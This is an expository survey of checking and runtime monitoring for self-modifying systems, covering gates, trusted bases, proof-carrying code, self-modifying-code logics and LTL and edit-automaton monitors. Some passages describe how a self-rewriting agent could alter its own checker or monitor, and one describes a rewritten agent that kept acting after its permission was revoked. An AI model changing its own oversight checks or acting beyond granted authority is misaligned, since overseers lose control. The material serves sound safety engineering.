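# Checking before execution and monitoring at runtime in systems that modify themselves

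## What can be checked, and when, in a system that rewrites itself

A self-modifying system is a computer system that can change its own program, or the rules and search methods that program uses. Its operators can examine a change before it takes effect and refuse it if it fails, or they can watch the system while it runs and step in when something goes wrong. Most of the theory behind both approaches comes from computer security and from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program does. Much of that theory concerns programs that stay the same once they start. Software agents built on large language models now edit their own code, so the program that runs may differ from the one that someone checked.

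### A tank with one valve

A controller regulates a hot-water tank through a valve on the inlet. Once a second it reads the water level and opens or closes the valve, while people in the building draw water at a rate it cannot predict. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each new setting for a few seconds because rapid switching wears it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses such a tank as its running example. The controller there has something to learn because the heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. This section extends the example by letting the controller also replace its own code when it finds a way to run the tank that uses less energy.

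Before execution, one could check a plan, a program or a self-rewrite. A plan is a finite list of actions, such as open, hold, hold, close, so checking it takes a finite number of steps. The person checking starts from the current water level and works through the list with the highest and lowest plausible flow rates to see whether the water stays within its limits.

A program has no fixed list of actions to check, because the controller chooses each action after a new reading. It runs indefinitely, so there are infinitely many possible runs. A check has to cover all of them, usually by showing that if the level is safe now and the controller follows its rule, the level will also be safe at the next reading.

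When a system rewrites itself, the check should examine the successor, the program proposed to replace the running version (the incumbent). *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models the incumbent and successor as programs p and q, and the check as a procedure V(p,q) that must halt with the answer 1 (install q) or 0 (keep p). *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the replacement as a "rewrite event", which is the time of the rewrite together with the new code. It uses this definition for the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

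Whether the tank overflows can also depend on when the rewrite happens. A successor may work correctly if it takes over when the tank is half full, but fail if it takes over one second after the valve opened, with the water near the top. The successor may also propose its own rewrites, so approving it covers later versions only if the argument for approval covered them too. A proof about "all runs" of a self-modifying program is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether those runs stop at the first rewrite or continue through it.

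### Traces and policies

Each of these checks compares behaviour with a requirement, and both must be stated precisely. A trace is the sequence of observable events that one run of a system produces. For the tank, it consists of a level reading and a valve setting for every second. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) distinguishes the run, which may go on for ever, from the execution, which is the finite part of the run that has happened so far and the only part available to an observer.

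Whether a mechanism can enforce a policy depends partly on what it can observe. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, model an untrusted program as a machine that writes its security-relevant events on a separate tape. The enforcement mechanism can read this tape but not the program's working memory. Enforcement can then fail because the mechanism lacks the computing power to work out that a violation is coming, or because the decisive event never appears on the tape. For example, if an overflow pipe is blocked and no sensor covers it, a more powerful monitor will not detect the blockage, but adding a sensor might help.

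A policy is a precise statement of which behaviour is permissible. In machine learning, the word usually means the learned rule by which an agent picks its actions, but that rule is better called the controller to avoid confusion. The tank's policy has three clauses, which forbid overflow, running dry and hasty switching. Each clause can be judged on a single trace. Hamlen and colleagues point out that some policies instead concern the whole set of runs a program could produce. For example, checking whether the valve's movements reveal when the residents are at home requires comparing runs.

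*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety and liveness, two kinds of property that recur throughout the subject. A property P is a set of infinite traces. It is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ lies outside P for every continuation β. This means that a violation occurs at an identifiable point and nothing later can repair it. "The tank never overflows" is a safety property. The rule about hasty switching is also one, although an observer needs several readings to detect a breach.

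P is a liveness property if every finite trace α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P. "The tank will eventually be full" is an example. The tank may still fill however long it has stood half empty, so no finite observation can refute the claim.

A small change in wording can turn a liveness property into a safety property, or the reverse. "The tank will be full within an hour" is a safety property because an hour of the trace is enough to show whether it holds. "Keep the valve open until the tank is full" combines the two kinds. It forbids closing the valve early, which is safety, and requires that the tank does fill, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

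### Gates, monitors and the parts they rest on

A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects a plan, program or self-rewrite before it takes effect. Hamlen and colleagues call this static analysis and require it to give an answer in finite time, so the gate may simulate the program as long as the simulation is sure to stop. The tank's gate might test each proposed successor on a thousand simulated days or require a mathematical proof. The evidence a gate examines is called a certificate, and certificates vary greatly in strength. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the word for a recorded pass on a suite of tests, and explicitly not for a formal proof.

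A monitor reads the trace as it unfolds. Leucker and Schallhart define it as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict, and in their account it typically does not interfere with the execution. The execution monitors of Hamlen and colleagues, however, intervene when a program is about to break the policy. A water tank monitor, for example, might only ring a bell when the water nears the top, or it might shut the valve.

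A gate is sound if it never accepts something that violates its requirement, and complete if it never rejects something that meets it. Moser and colleagues define these properties for the case where the requirement is improvement. With J(p) for the true quality of program p, soundness means that V(p,q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p), and completeness is the converse. The definitions also apply when the requirement is only that the successor never lets the tank overflow. A gate that rejects every successor is sound but useless. A gate that accepts only controllers that shut the valve at half full is also sound for overflow, but it rejects many good controllers, so it is far from complete. For many requirements, no gate can be both sound and complete, for reasons from computability theory.

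All such claims assume that certain parts work. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the trusted computing base as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as all the protection mechanisms, including firmware, that enforce a security policy. The tank's trusted base contains the level sensor, the valve motor, the gate, the computer the gate runs on, and the loader that installs the approved code.

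The trusted part of the system need not include whatever invented the successor. Lampson and colleagues make the same point about access control. Gathering the evidence for a decision may involve searching distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can check it. If an untrusted component fails, such a system may wrongly refuse a request, but it will not wrongly grant one. For the tank, a bad proposer wastes time and yields few acceptable rewrites, but the gate remains sound as long as the proposer cannot tamper with it.

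### Six things the system may change

In a self-modifying system, the component that proposes changes can sometimes alter the check that approves them, because that check is also software. How far an earlier guarantee still holds after a rewrite depends on which part of the system the rewrite changed.

| What changes | Example in the tank | What the change puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The controller | A new rule for when to open the valve | Proofs and test results about the old rule |
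| The inference control | Looking for short proofs before long ones | Which conclusions the reasoner reaches in time |
| The inference rules | Accepting "it held every day so far" as a proof | Whether a proved statement is true |
| The world model or the set of actions | A new estimate of the inflow; a second valve | The assumptions of earlier proofs |
| The specification | Counting a small overflow as acceptable | What "safe" meant in an earlier verdict |
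| The checker | An edit to the gate or the monitor | Every later verdict |

Inference control is the part of a reasoner that chooses which inference to try next, whereas the inference rules determine which inferences are valid. *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (Kowalski, 1979) makes this distinction for algorithms in general, with the logic component determining what an algorithm means and the control component affecting only its efficiency. A new search order is therefore the mildest change in the table as far as the truth of the reasoner's conclusions is concerned. But a controller that has one second to decide may act differently with a new search order, because it will have found different proofs in that time.

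*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) gives separate formal models of a change of controller and a change of specification. In the first, an action replaces the agent's future decision rule but not its utility function, which measures what the agent pursues. In the second, an action replaces the utility function, and the agent's behaviour changes as a result. The two cases are largely similar, but some pitfalls occur only when the utility function can change.

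Actual agents do not always keep these parts in separate files. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and evaluates the results, uses a fixed, handcrafted mechanism to produce its instructions for self-improvement. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes that fixed mechanism by combining the agent that performs tasks and the agent that modifies agents into a single editable program. As long as a separate gate still checks the results, such a system is changing its controller and its way of searching for improvements. It is much more serious if the checking code is inside the editable program, because the system can then change its checker as well.

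*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) divides changes along five axes: what agents can represent, how they search, how information flows, what computing resources they have, and how they choose among modifications. It examines whether the family of predictors an agent can reach stays bounded, which determines what guarantees about learning from data remain possible. The table instead sorts changes by the part of the argument they affect, which is more useful for a guarantee like "the tank never overflows".

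### The gap between check and use

Even a sound gate with an intact trusted base leaves a gap that security engineers call time of check to time of use. In *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues trace the idea to McPhee, who in 1974 described an interval between a validity check and the operation that relies on it, during which someone can deliberately alter what was checked. In one of their examples, a mail server confirms that a user's inbox is not a link to another file, then opens it to add a message. If the user replaces the inbox with a link to the system's password file between those two steps, the server writes into the password file.

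*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes these race conditions as a change in the object that a name refers to between one reference and the next. "The tank's controller" can also come to refer to a different object. An engineer who verifies the controller on Monday and starts it on Friday has verified only Monday's version, which may not be the one that runs.

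Agents that work in steps are exposed to the same flaw. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks from an existing benchmark, each requiring at least two calls to outside tools, and judged by hand that 56 contain a possible instance. For example, one call might read a calendar or an inbox, and a later call might assume that nothing has changed since. These are potential vulnerabilities, not observed attacks. Research on them is still thin, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, places only two papers in this category.

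In a self-modifying system, both the code and the conditions it runs under can change after a check. The code changes when the system rewrites itself again, or when the loader installs something other than the code that was checked. Engineers can largely prevent unchecked code from running by tying each approval to the exact code, so that any alteration requires a new check.

A proof completed before execution cannot guarantee that the conditions it assumes will continue to hold. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) proves that a water tank's controller keeps the level within its limits, given a simple model of the flow and a maximum time between control decisions. If someone fits a wider inlet pipe, the proof remains correct for the model but no longer applies to the tank. *ModelPlex* therefore adds a monitor that compares the real system with the model at runtime and, when the two diverge,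 hands control to a fail-safe action verified in advance. This still requires assuming a bound on how far the real system departs from the model.

Zhang and colleagues describe a software agent that has to check its permission before every protected action. To reduce overhead, a rewrite makes the agent store the result and check again only when the version number of its access token changes. The rewritten agent passes the full set of tests. Later the service introduces delegated permission, which somebody upstream can revoke without changing the token's version. After a revocation, the agent keeps acting without authority, even though its code hasn't changed since it passed the tests.

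A monitor observes what the current version does under current conditions, so it avoids much of this difficulty. It can also work without a model of the system. Leucker and Schallhart expected monitoring to become a major technique for adaptive systems, whose behaviour changes over time and is hard to analyse before execution. But a monitor can detect a problem too late to prevent it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before anything abnormal shows. Similarly, a tank monitor that waits until the water reaches the brim reacts too late if the valve has just opened and must stay open for a few more seconds. To act in time, the monitor has to predict the water level, which requires a model of the tank, and that model's assumptions can go out of date.

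A monitor also observes only one run. A year without an alarm is good evidence that the system works under that year's pattern of demand, but rather weak evidence about patterns that never came up. A proof covers those patterns too, wherever its assumptions hold. A system that can rewrite its controller may also be able to rewrite its monitor.

Calling a self-modifying system "verified" is of little use without stating what changed, which guarantee still holds after the change, and on what assumptions. The change may be to the controller, the inference control, the inference rules, the world model or actions, the specification, or the checker.

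## Proof-carrying code and proofs about code that changes

Proof-carrying code comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy of the computer that will run it, and the computer checks the proof before running the code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced the method for operating-system kernels. A kernel, the core of an operating system, can access all of the machine's memory. Applications run faster if they can install some of their own code in the kernel, but one stray write from that code could corrupt everything else. A self-modifying system has a similar problem with each successor, because its gate has to check code from a source that may be unreliable.

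### From policy to proof

The host, the computer that will run the code, first publishes a policy with three parts. The first is a set of proof rules, mostly ordinary logic plus facts about 64-bit arithmetic. The second is a precondition, which lists what the host guarantees whenever it calls the foreign code, such as which memory addresses the code may read. The third is a verification-condition generator, a program that turns machine code into a logical formula.

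The generator is based on an imaginary processor that behaves like the real one, except that it tests every address before reading or writing there and gets stuck if the address is off limits. A program is safe if it never makes this processor get stuck. The generator produces a formula, called the verification condition, that is true only if all those tests would succeed. Once someone has proved the formula, the real processor can run the program without the tests.

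The producer of the code runs the same generator, looks for a proof of the formula, and sends the code and proof together in one file. The host recomputes the formula from the code itself and checks that the proof proves exactly that formula. If it does, the host can run the code any number of times without further checks. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, calls the three stages certification, validation and execution.

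Computing the formula a second time ties the proof to the code. If someone alters an instruction in transit, the formula will very likely change, and the old proof will no longer fit. Altered code can get through only if it still obeys the policy, but it might be useless. For example, the host would accept a program that does nothing in place of a working one.

### Four instructions and their proof

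Suppose the host holds a network packet in memory. It guarantees that register r1 (a register is a storage slot inside the processor) will contain the packet's address and that r2 will contain its length in bytes, which is at least 64. It also guarantees that the code may read any 8-byte word that starts inside the packet, at offset 0, 8, 16 and so on. Necula and Lee used these guarantees as a precondition, with a few more clauses, in their main experiment. The made-up program below fetches the ninth word, at offset 64, if the packet is long enough to have one.

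| Line | Instruction | What must be true just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set r4 to r2 − 64 | If r2 − 64 ≠ 0, address r1 + 64 is readable |
| 2 | If r4 = 0, skip to line 4 | If r4 ≠ 0, address r1 + 64 is readable |
| 3 | Load the word at address r1 + 64 into r0 | Address r1 + 64 is readable |
| 4 | Return | Nothing |

The generator fills in the right-hand column from the bottom up. The return on line 4 requires nothing. The load on line 3 requires a readable address. Line 2 makes that requirement conditional, because the load happens only if r4 is not zero. Line 1 gives r4 its value, so the generator takes the condition for line 2 and replaces r4 with r2 − 64. Writing Pre for the precondition and rd(a) for "the code may read address a", the verification condition for the whole program is

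Pre ⇒ (r2 − 64 ≠ 0 ⇒ rd(r1 + 64)), for all values of the registers and memory.

To prove it, assume that Pre holds and that r2 − 64 is not zero. Pre implies r2 ≥ 64, so r2 is greater than 64. The offset 64 is then a multiple of 8 inside the packet, and Pre implies that the word there is readable. The host checks a version of this proof that also gives the rule justifying each step.

Without line 2, the formula would be Pre ⇒ rd(r1 + 64). This is false for a packet of exactly 64 bytes, so the producer could not prove it and the host would reject the program, even if every packet that arrived were longer.

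Working backwards through a loop would never end, so the producer annotates a point in each loop with an invariant, a statement that must hold every time the program reaches that point. One of Necula's examples adds up the numbers in a list, and its invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. The generator then treats the stretches of code between invariants as separate small programs. The host does not have to trust the annotations, since a false invariant leads to a formula that nobody can prove.

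### The packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, which are small routines that select which incoming network packets to pass to an application. They wrote four filters in DEC Alpha assembly language. The policy allowed a filter to read the packet, to read and write a 16-byte scratch area, and to branch only forwards, which ruled out loops.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check the proof (ms) |
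|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network and compared them with three other ways of keeping a filter safe. The Berkeley Packet Filter, the standard method at the time, was about ten times slower. It interprets the filter inside the kernel and checks its memory accesses as it runs. The proof-carrying filters were about 25% faster than those using software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code before memory operations. Filters written in the safe part of Modula-3 were also slower than the proof-carrying ones.

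Checking the proof takes time at the start, so the method saves time overall only after enough packets have arrived. For the TCP filter, this took 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley filter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute to arrive.

The comparison with fault isolation was slightly uneven because the fault-isolated filters could read anywhere in a 2,048-byte block around the packet, a looser policy than the proof-carrying filters obeyed. A bigger limitation is that the programs had at most 47 instructions and no loops, and the policy covered only memory and termination. A filter that picked out entirely the wrong packets would have passed. Similarly, a tank controller with a proof of memory safety could still let the tank overflow. Proving that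 it won't would require a formula that describes the water as well as the code.

### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

A proof is a finite series of steps, and a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of C code. No comparably simple procedure can find proofs, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues point out that theorem provers therefore tend to become large and ugly. No prover of limited size can handle everything, so people keep adding features until it proves the theorems they need. A bug in the prover does not endanger the host, because the prover is outside the trusted base.

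Necula and Lee's prover, which they admitted was a toy, took five to ten seconds per filter when it ran without a programmer's help. At first, it sometimes could not continue until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic. Loops were harder, and in a separate test with a 39-instruction checksum routine, they had to write the loop invariant by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's own C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they called invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

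A producer who cannot find a proof can change the program to make the proof easier, for instance by adding a runtime test like line 2 of the example. The test slows the program slightly. If the program has many branches in a row, the proof can also become very long, in the worst case exponentially longer than the program. Adding invariants between the branches helps keep the proof shorter.

### What the host has to trust

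The trusted base of ordinary proof-carrying code includes the verification-condition generator, the logical axioms and the rules about data types, as well as the small proof checker (Appel, 2001, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*). The generator is the biggest concern. In one commercial system it was a 23,000-line C program, and a bug in it would lead the code's producer to prove the wrong formula and the consumer to check that same formula.

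*A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felty, 1999) removed the generator. It defined each machine instruction directly in logic, as a relation between the registers and memory before and after the instruction runs. The relation for a load holds only if the address is readable, so an unsafe load has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach either has a next state or has safely handed control back to the host. The theorem to prove is about the numbers in memory that make up the program. The producer proves the rules about data types as lemmas, whereas previously the host had to accept them. This approach is called foundational proof-carrying code because its proofs start from the foundations of logic.

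Their first example has two instructions, one to load a word and one to jump back to the caller. The proof needs a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. This statement describes what holds before each instruction. Before the load, for example, register 1 contains a readable address and register 7 contains a valid return address. To complete the proof, one shows that the load leads to the state the jump requires and that the jump leads back to the caller.

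Appel, Michael and colleagues later measured how small the trusted base could be. Their system's trusted base had fewer than 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system for Java and between 50,000 and 200,000 for ordinary Java systems. In their system, 1,865 lines define the processor and what "safe" means, leaving roughly 800 for the checker. Most of the trusted base is therefore the statement of the theorem, and even a perfect checker cannot catch an error in how that statement describes the processor.

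Foundational proof-carrying code requires more work from whoever writes the proofs. By 2001, Appel's group had about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proof but still could not handle data structures that change after they are created. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* project page, by 2005 the group had all the components of a system that compiles programs in the language ML to machine code, with a checkable proof that the machine code stays within its permitted memory.

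### When the program overwrites itself

All of these proofs assume that the processor runs the instructions that the generator or the theorem describes. The packet-filter policy guarantees this indirectly, because a filter can write only to its scratch area and so cannot change its own code.

Appel and Felty make the assumption explicit by including in the invariant for their two-instruction program that memory still holds those two instructions. In a longer example, the program occupies addresses 100 to 299 and creates new records in free memory. The proof has to show that the pointer to free memory never drops below 300, since otherwise a new record could overwrite the program. They say their definitions also allow proofs about programs that overwrite themselves, but they don't give one.

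In 2007 Cai, Shao and Vaynberg developed a logic for certifying self-modifying programs. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019) describes the logic's central idea as treating code like any other data structure. The logic builds on Hoare logic, in which {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the code C runs, Q will be true afterwards. Normally C is fixed, and P and Q do not describe it. If code is treated as data, P and Q can state which bytes of code are at which addresses, just as they describe the rest of memory. An instruction that overwrites part of the program is then an ordinary memory write, and Q describes the changed code.

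Proofs about code that changes would be unmanageable if every write could affect every statement about memory. The logic therefore borrows from separation logic, whose operator ∗ joins statements about parts of memory that do not overlap. By its frame rule, a proof of {P} C {Q} also establishes {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, where R describes a part of memory that C does not touch. So if one block of code is proved to rewrite another correctly, everything already proved about a third block still holds.

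According to Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Cai and colleagues divide code into blocks that may overlap and may or may not be in memory at a given moment. When execution reaches an address, one of the blocks belonging to that address must be present. They verified many small example programs this way, including some that generate code as they run. Their proofs show that a program gives the right result if it finishes, but not that it finishes.

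### A compiler that rewrites its own jumps

Myreen used a similar but simpler logic to verify a larger program, a just-in-time compiler. Such a compiler translates a program into machine code while the program runs. The compiler's input language has eight instructions, and one version of the compiler translates a piece of the program only when execution first reaches it.

Suppose a program contains a branch to instruction 12, which the compiler has not yet translated. The compiler cannot write a direct jump because the target code does not exist yet, so it writes five bytes of machine code that put the number 12 in a register and call the code generator. When the processor runs these bytes, the generator checks a table for a translation of instruction 12. If there is none, it translates that stretch of the program and places the new code in memory. It then overwrites the five bytes with a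 direct jump to the new code, which the processor follows the next time it takes the branch. Branches that the program never takes keep their original bytes, so the finished machine code depends on the input.

It would be hopeless to prove something separately about every version of the code that could arise. Myreen's invariant instead describes what they have in common:

- The five bytes at each branch are either a call to the generator with the right instruction number or a direct jump to the address that the table gives for that instruction.
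- Wherever the table gives an address, the correct translation is at that address.
- The code generator itself is still in memory.

The proof shows that the invariant is true after the first piece of translation and that every later step preserves it, including the steps that overwrite code. So whenever the original program would finish, the machine code also finishes, with the right result. Self-modification roughly doubled the length of the proof scripts, from 1,231 lines for a version that translates the whole program before running it to 2,550 for this one. Myreen could also reuse more than 8,000 lines from earlier projects.

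Myreen also dealt with a hardware problem that Cai and colleagues left out. Processors keep copies of recent instructions in a cache, and these copies may be out of date, so a program can overwrite an instruction correctly and still run the old one. This is another case of the gap between check and use. Myreen's logic treats newly written bytes as data until the program performs a particular kind of jump, which Myreen assumes clears the cache. Intel's manual describes the safe procedure rather vaguely, so Myreen assumed as little as possible, but the assumption is still part of the trusted base.

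### Code that nobody described in advance

Myreen's theorem applies even to input programs written after the proof was complete, because all the machine code that will ever appear comes from one fixed translator and has a form that the invariant describes. The proof doesn't require a list of possible rewrites, but it does require an invariant that describes them. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* notes that in the logic of Cai and colleagues, people have to write such invariants by hand.

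The theorem also covers only the translation. If a tank controller written in Myreen's input language would flood the building, the verified compiler will produce code that floods it too.

This kind of proof would suit a tank controller that adjusts itself within known limits. Suppose the controller occasionally overwrites the water level at which it shuts the valve, always with a number between 40 and 80 centimetres. The invariant can include that range, and the proof then has to show that no number in it leads to an overflow. But if a search program or a language model will later invent a new controller, nobody can put its form into the invariant in advance. The invariant could include a clause like "whatever code is stored here is safe", but then something has to ensure that the clause is true.

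The permanent part of the system could use a proof checker to install new code only if it came with a valid proof, as a host does in proof-carrying code. The original proof could then cover the installer permanently, while each new controller would need its own proof. An agent faces further difficulties if it has to prove things about a successor that also reasons by proof.

*LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* mentions earlier work showing how to convert any self-modifying program into one that does not modify itself. For example, an interpreter can read the changing program as data while its own code stays the same. This does not avoid the problem, because a proof about what the whole system does must still cover every program the interpreter might read, including those created later.

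The permanent part must also be protected from changes by the code it installs. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) assumes that machine code may change anything while it runs, including itself, so each theorem comes with a list of the registers and memory that a run is allowed to change. If the list for a new controller does not include the checker's memory, the theorem about that controller also proves that it does not change the checker.

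Proofs about real self-modifying programs are still rare. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) extends a tool for analysing machine code to handle programs that change some of their own instructions. It verifies a toy example in detail but only sketches a proof for a hot patcher, which replaces code in a running system.

New proofs are becoming easier to obtain. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. Its developers wanted it to support data that can change after being created, which made the old invariant false. People began repairing the proof in the usual way, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex then helped complete it. The paper was inspired by a report in which Claude Code, a similar agent from Anthropic, helped produce a machine-checked proof about part of a compiler within a few days. A proof gives the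 same guarantee whether a person or an AI system found it.

The host must keep control of what the proof must show. Appel, Michael and colleagues warn that an untrusted producer must not be able to add axioms or replace the theorem with one that guarantees nothing. Necula and Lee considered letting producers propose new policies while the system is running, with the host accepting a policy only if it could establish that the policy still implied some basic notion of safety.

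## How a runtime monitor reaches a verdict and intervenes

A monitor needs a requirement that it can evaluate from the trace so far, but it does not need a proof about the program. Engineers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977 to describe infinite traces. Software then translates the formula into a monitor.

### Always, eventually and until

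At each position in a trace, some basic statements are true, such as "the valve is open". LTL combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators that refer to later positions:

- "Always p", written G p, means that p holds now and at every later position.
- "Eventually p", written F p, means that p holds now or at some later position.
- "p until q", written p U q, means that q holds now or later, and that p holds at every position before then.

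"The tank never overflows" becomes G ¬overflow, where ¬ means "not". If the valve must also stay shut until the level sensor has passed a self-test, that requirement is ¬open U tested. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use a formula of the same form for the rule that a C++ program should not start new threads before it has finished initialising.

### Three verdicts

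LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, but a monitor only ever has a finite one. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. For a finite trace u and a requirement φ, the verdict is

- true, if uσ satisfies φ for every infinite continuation σ;
- false, if uσ satisfies φ for no infinite continuation σ;
- inconclusive, otherwise.

With only two verdicts, a monitor for G ¬overflow would have to report "true" as long as the tank has not overflowed, even though the next reading could show an overflow. Leucker and Schallhart state two principles that the three verdicts satisfy. Impartiality means that a monitor never reports true or false if a later event could overturn that verdict. Anticipation means that it reports true or false as soon as every possible continuation would lead to the same verdict.

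"All continuations" includes physically impossible ones, such as the water level falling while the inlet valve is open and nobody is drawing water. The monitor therefore still reports "inconclusive" when an overflow has become unavoidable. A shield, a monitor computed in advance from a model of the system, can rule out such continuations.

### From a formula to a small machine

The method of Bauer and colleagues first builds two automata, one for φ and one for ¬φ. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them as it reads events. An algorithm then checks each state and marks it as dead if no infinite trace starting there would be accepted.

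The monitor then runs both automata on the same trace. If the automaton for φ has only dead states left, no continuation can satisfy the requirement, so the verdict is false. If the automaton for ¬φ has only dead states left, no continuation can violate it, so the verdict is true. Until then, the verdict is inconclusive. Finally, the method combines the two automata into one machine and merges states that behave alike, which gives the smallest possible deterministic monitor.

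For ¬open U tested, the result has three states, which one could label waiting, satisfied and violated. The monitor starts in the waiting state. A passed self-test moves it to satisfied, and an open valve without a passed self-test moves it to violated. Here is a short trace:

| Second | Valve | Self-test passed? | State | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shut | No | Waiting | Inconclusive |
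| 2 | Shut | No | Waiting | Inconclusive |
| 3 | Shut | Yes | Satisfied | True |
| 4 | Open | No new test | Satisfied | True |

If the valve had opened at second 2, the monitor would have moved to the violated state and stayed there. It can stop reading the trace once it reaches either final state. If the valve stays shut and the self-test never finishes, the monitor stays in the waiting state forever. The infinite trace violates the requirement, because "until" requires the test to pass eventually, but the monitor cannot detect this from any finite part of the trace.

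In the worst case, the number of states in a monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of its formula. Bauer and colleagues tried their method on 97 formulas from a survey of real specifications. The monitors for 54 of them can reach a verdict, and these monitors had about as many states as their formulas had symbols.

### Requirements that never get a verdict

The other 43 formulas each produced a monitor with a single state, which always reports "inconclusive". The requirement "every request is eventually answered", written G(request → F answer) in LTL, has the same problem. Any finite trace, however many requests it leaves open, can be extended to an infinite trace that satisfies the requirement (an answer comes next and no more requests follow) or to one that violates it (a request comes next and no answer ever follows), so the monitor can never reach a verdict of true or false.

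Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace an ugly prefix if no further events could lead to a verdict of true or false. A requirement is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. "Every request is eventually answered" is not monitorable, because even the empty trace is an ugly prefix. Adding a deadline, such as ten steps, turns the requirement into a safety property that a monitor can check, but someone has to choose the deadline.

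All safety properties are monitorable, and so are some other requirements. Suppose the tank has a normal mode, a maintenance mode and a fault mode. The rule is that it either stays in normal mode for ever, or stays in normal or maintenance mode until an engineer signs off. A sign-off makes the verdict true, and a fault before the sign-off makes it false. One of these could always happen next, so there are no ugly prefixes. But a tank that stays in maintenance mode for ever violates the rule, and no finite part of the trace shows the violation, so this is not a safety property. If a monitor for a safety property never raised an alarm over an infinite run, the property would have held. For this rule, the verdict stays inconclusive during both endless normal operation and endless maintenance, though only normal operation obeys the rule.

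### Halting the run

A monitor that can intervene has to act on each event before the event takes effect. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that stop a program when it is about to violate a policy, and specifies the policies with security automata. The program runs alongside a simulation of the automaton, and each step the program is about to take becomes the automaton's next input. If the automaton has a transition for that input, the program may take the step. Otherwise the monitor halts the program.

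Schneider's example is a policy against sending messages after reading a file, which prevents a program from leaking what it has read. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The "no file read" state allows every action, and reading a file moves the automaton to "file read", which has a transition for every action except sending. A program that tries to send, read and send again completes the first two actions but halts before the third.

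Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose violations can be recognised after finitely many steps and remain violations whatever follows. If a policy instead rejects a finite trace but accepts a longer trace that begins with it, the monitor has to prevent the shorter trace in case the program stops there. This also prevents the acceptable longer trace, so the monitor cannot enforce the policy exactly.

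A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties, because it has no way to prevent their violation. Schneider gives the example "nobody waits for a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds". Halting the program does not stop time from passing, so the wait continues. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, halting the program prevents a violation. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that use software tools, Basin and colleagues later distinguished the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

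### Holding actions back

Schneider also considered a milder response, in which the monitor notifies the program that it has refused a step and lets it try another. This does not allow the monitor to enforce any more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also hold actions back and release them later.

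An edit automaton is a monitor that, at each step, reads the action the program is attempting and either suppresses it or inserts an action of its own into the output. Only the output reaches the outside world. To allow an action, the automaton inserts a copy and then suppresses the original. To halt the program, it suppresses every action from then on.

To enforce a policy, a monitor must always produce output that obeys it, and must leave the program's actions unchanged if they already obey it. Without the second requirement, a monitor that suppressed every action would count as enforcing almost any policy.

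One of their examples is the policy that a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. This is not a safety property, because adding an audit can always repair a trace that lacks one. Suppose a program changes two records and then writes an audit entry:

| The program attempts | The edit automaton outputs |
|---|---|
| Change record A | Nothing yet |
| Change record B | Nothing yet |
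| Write the audit entry | Change A, change B, write the audit entry |

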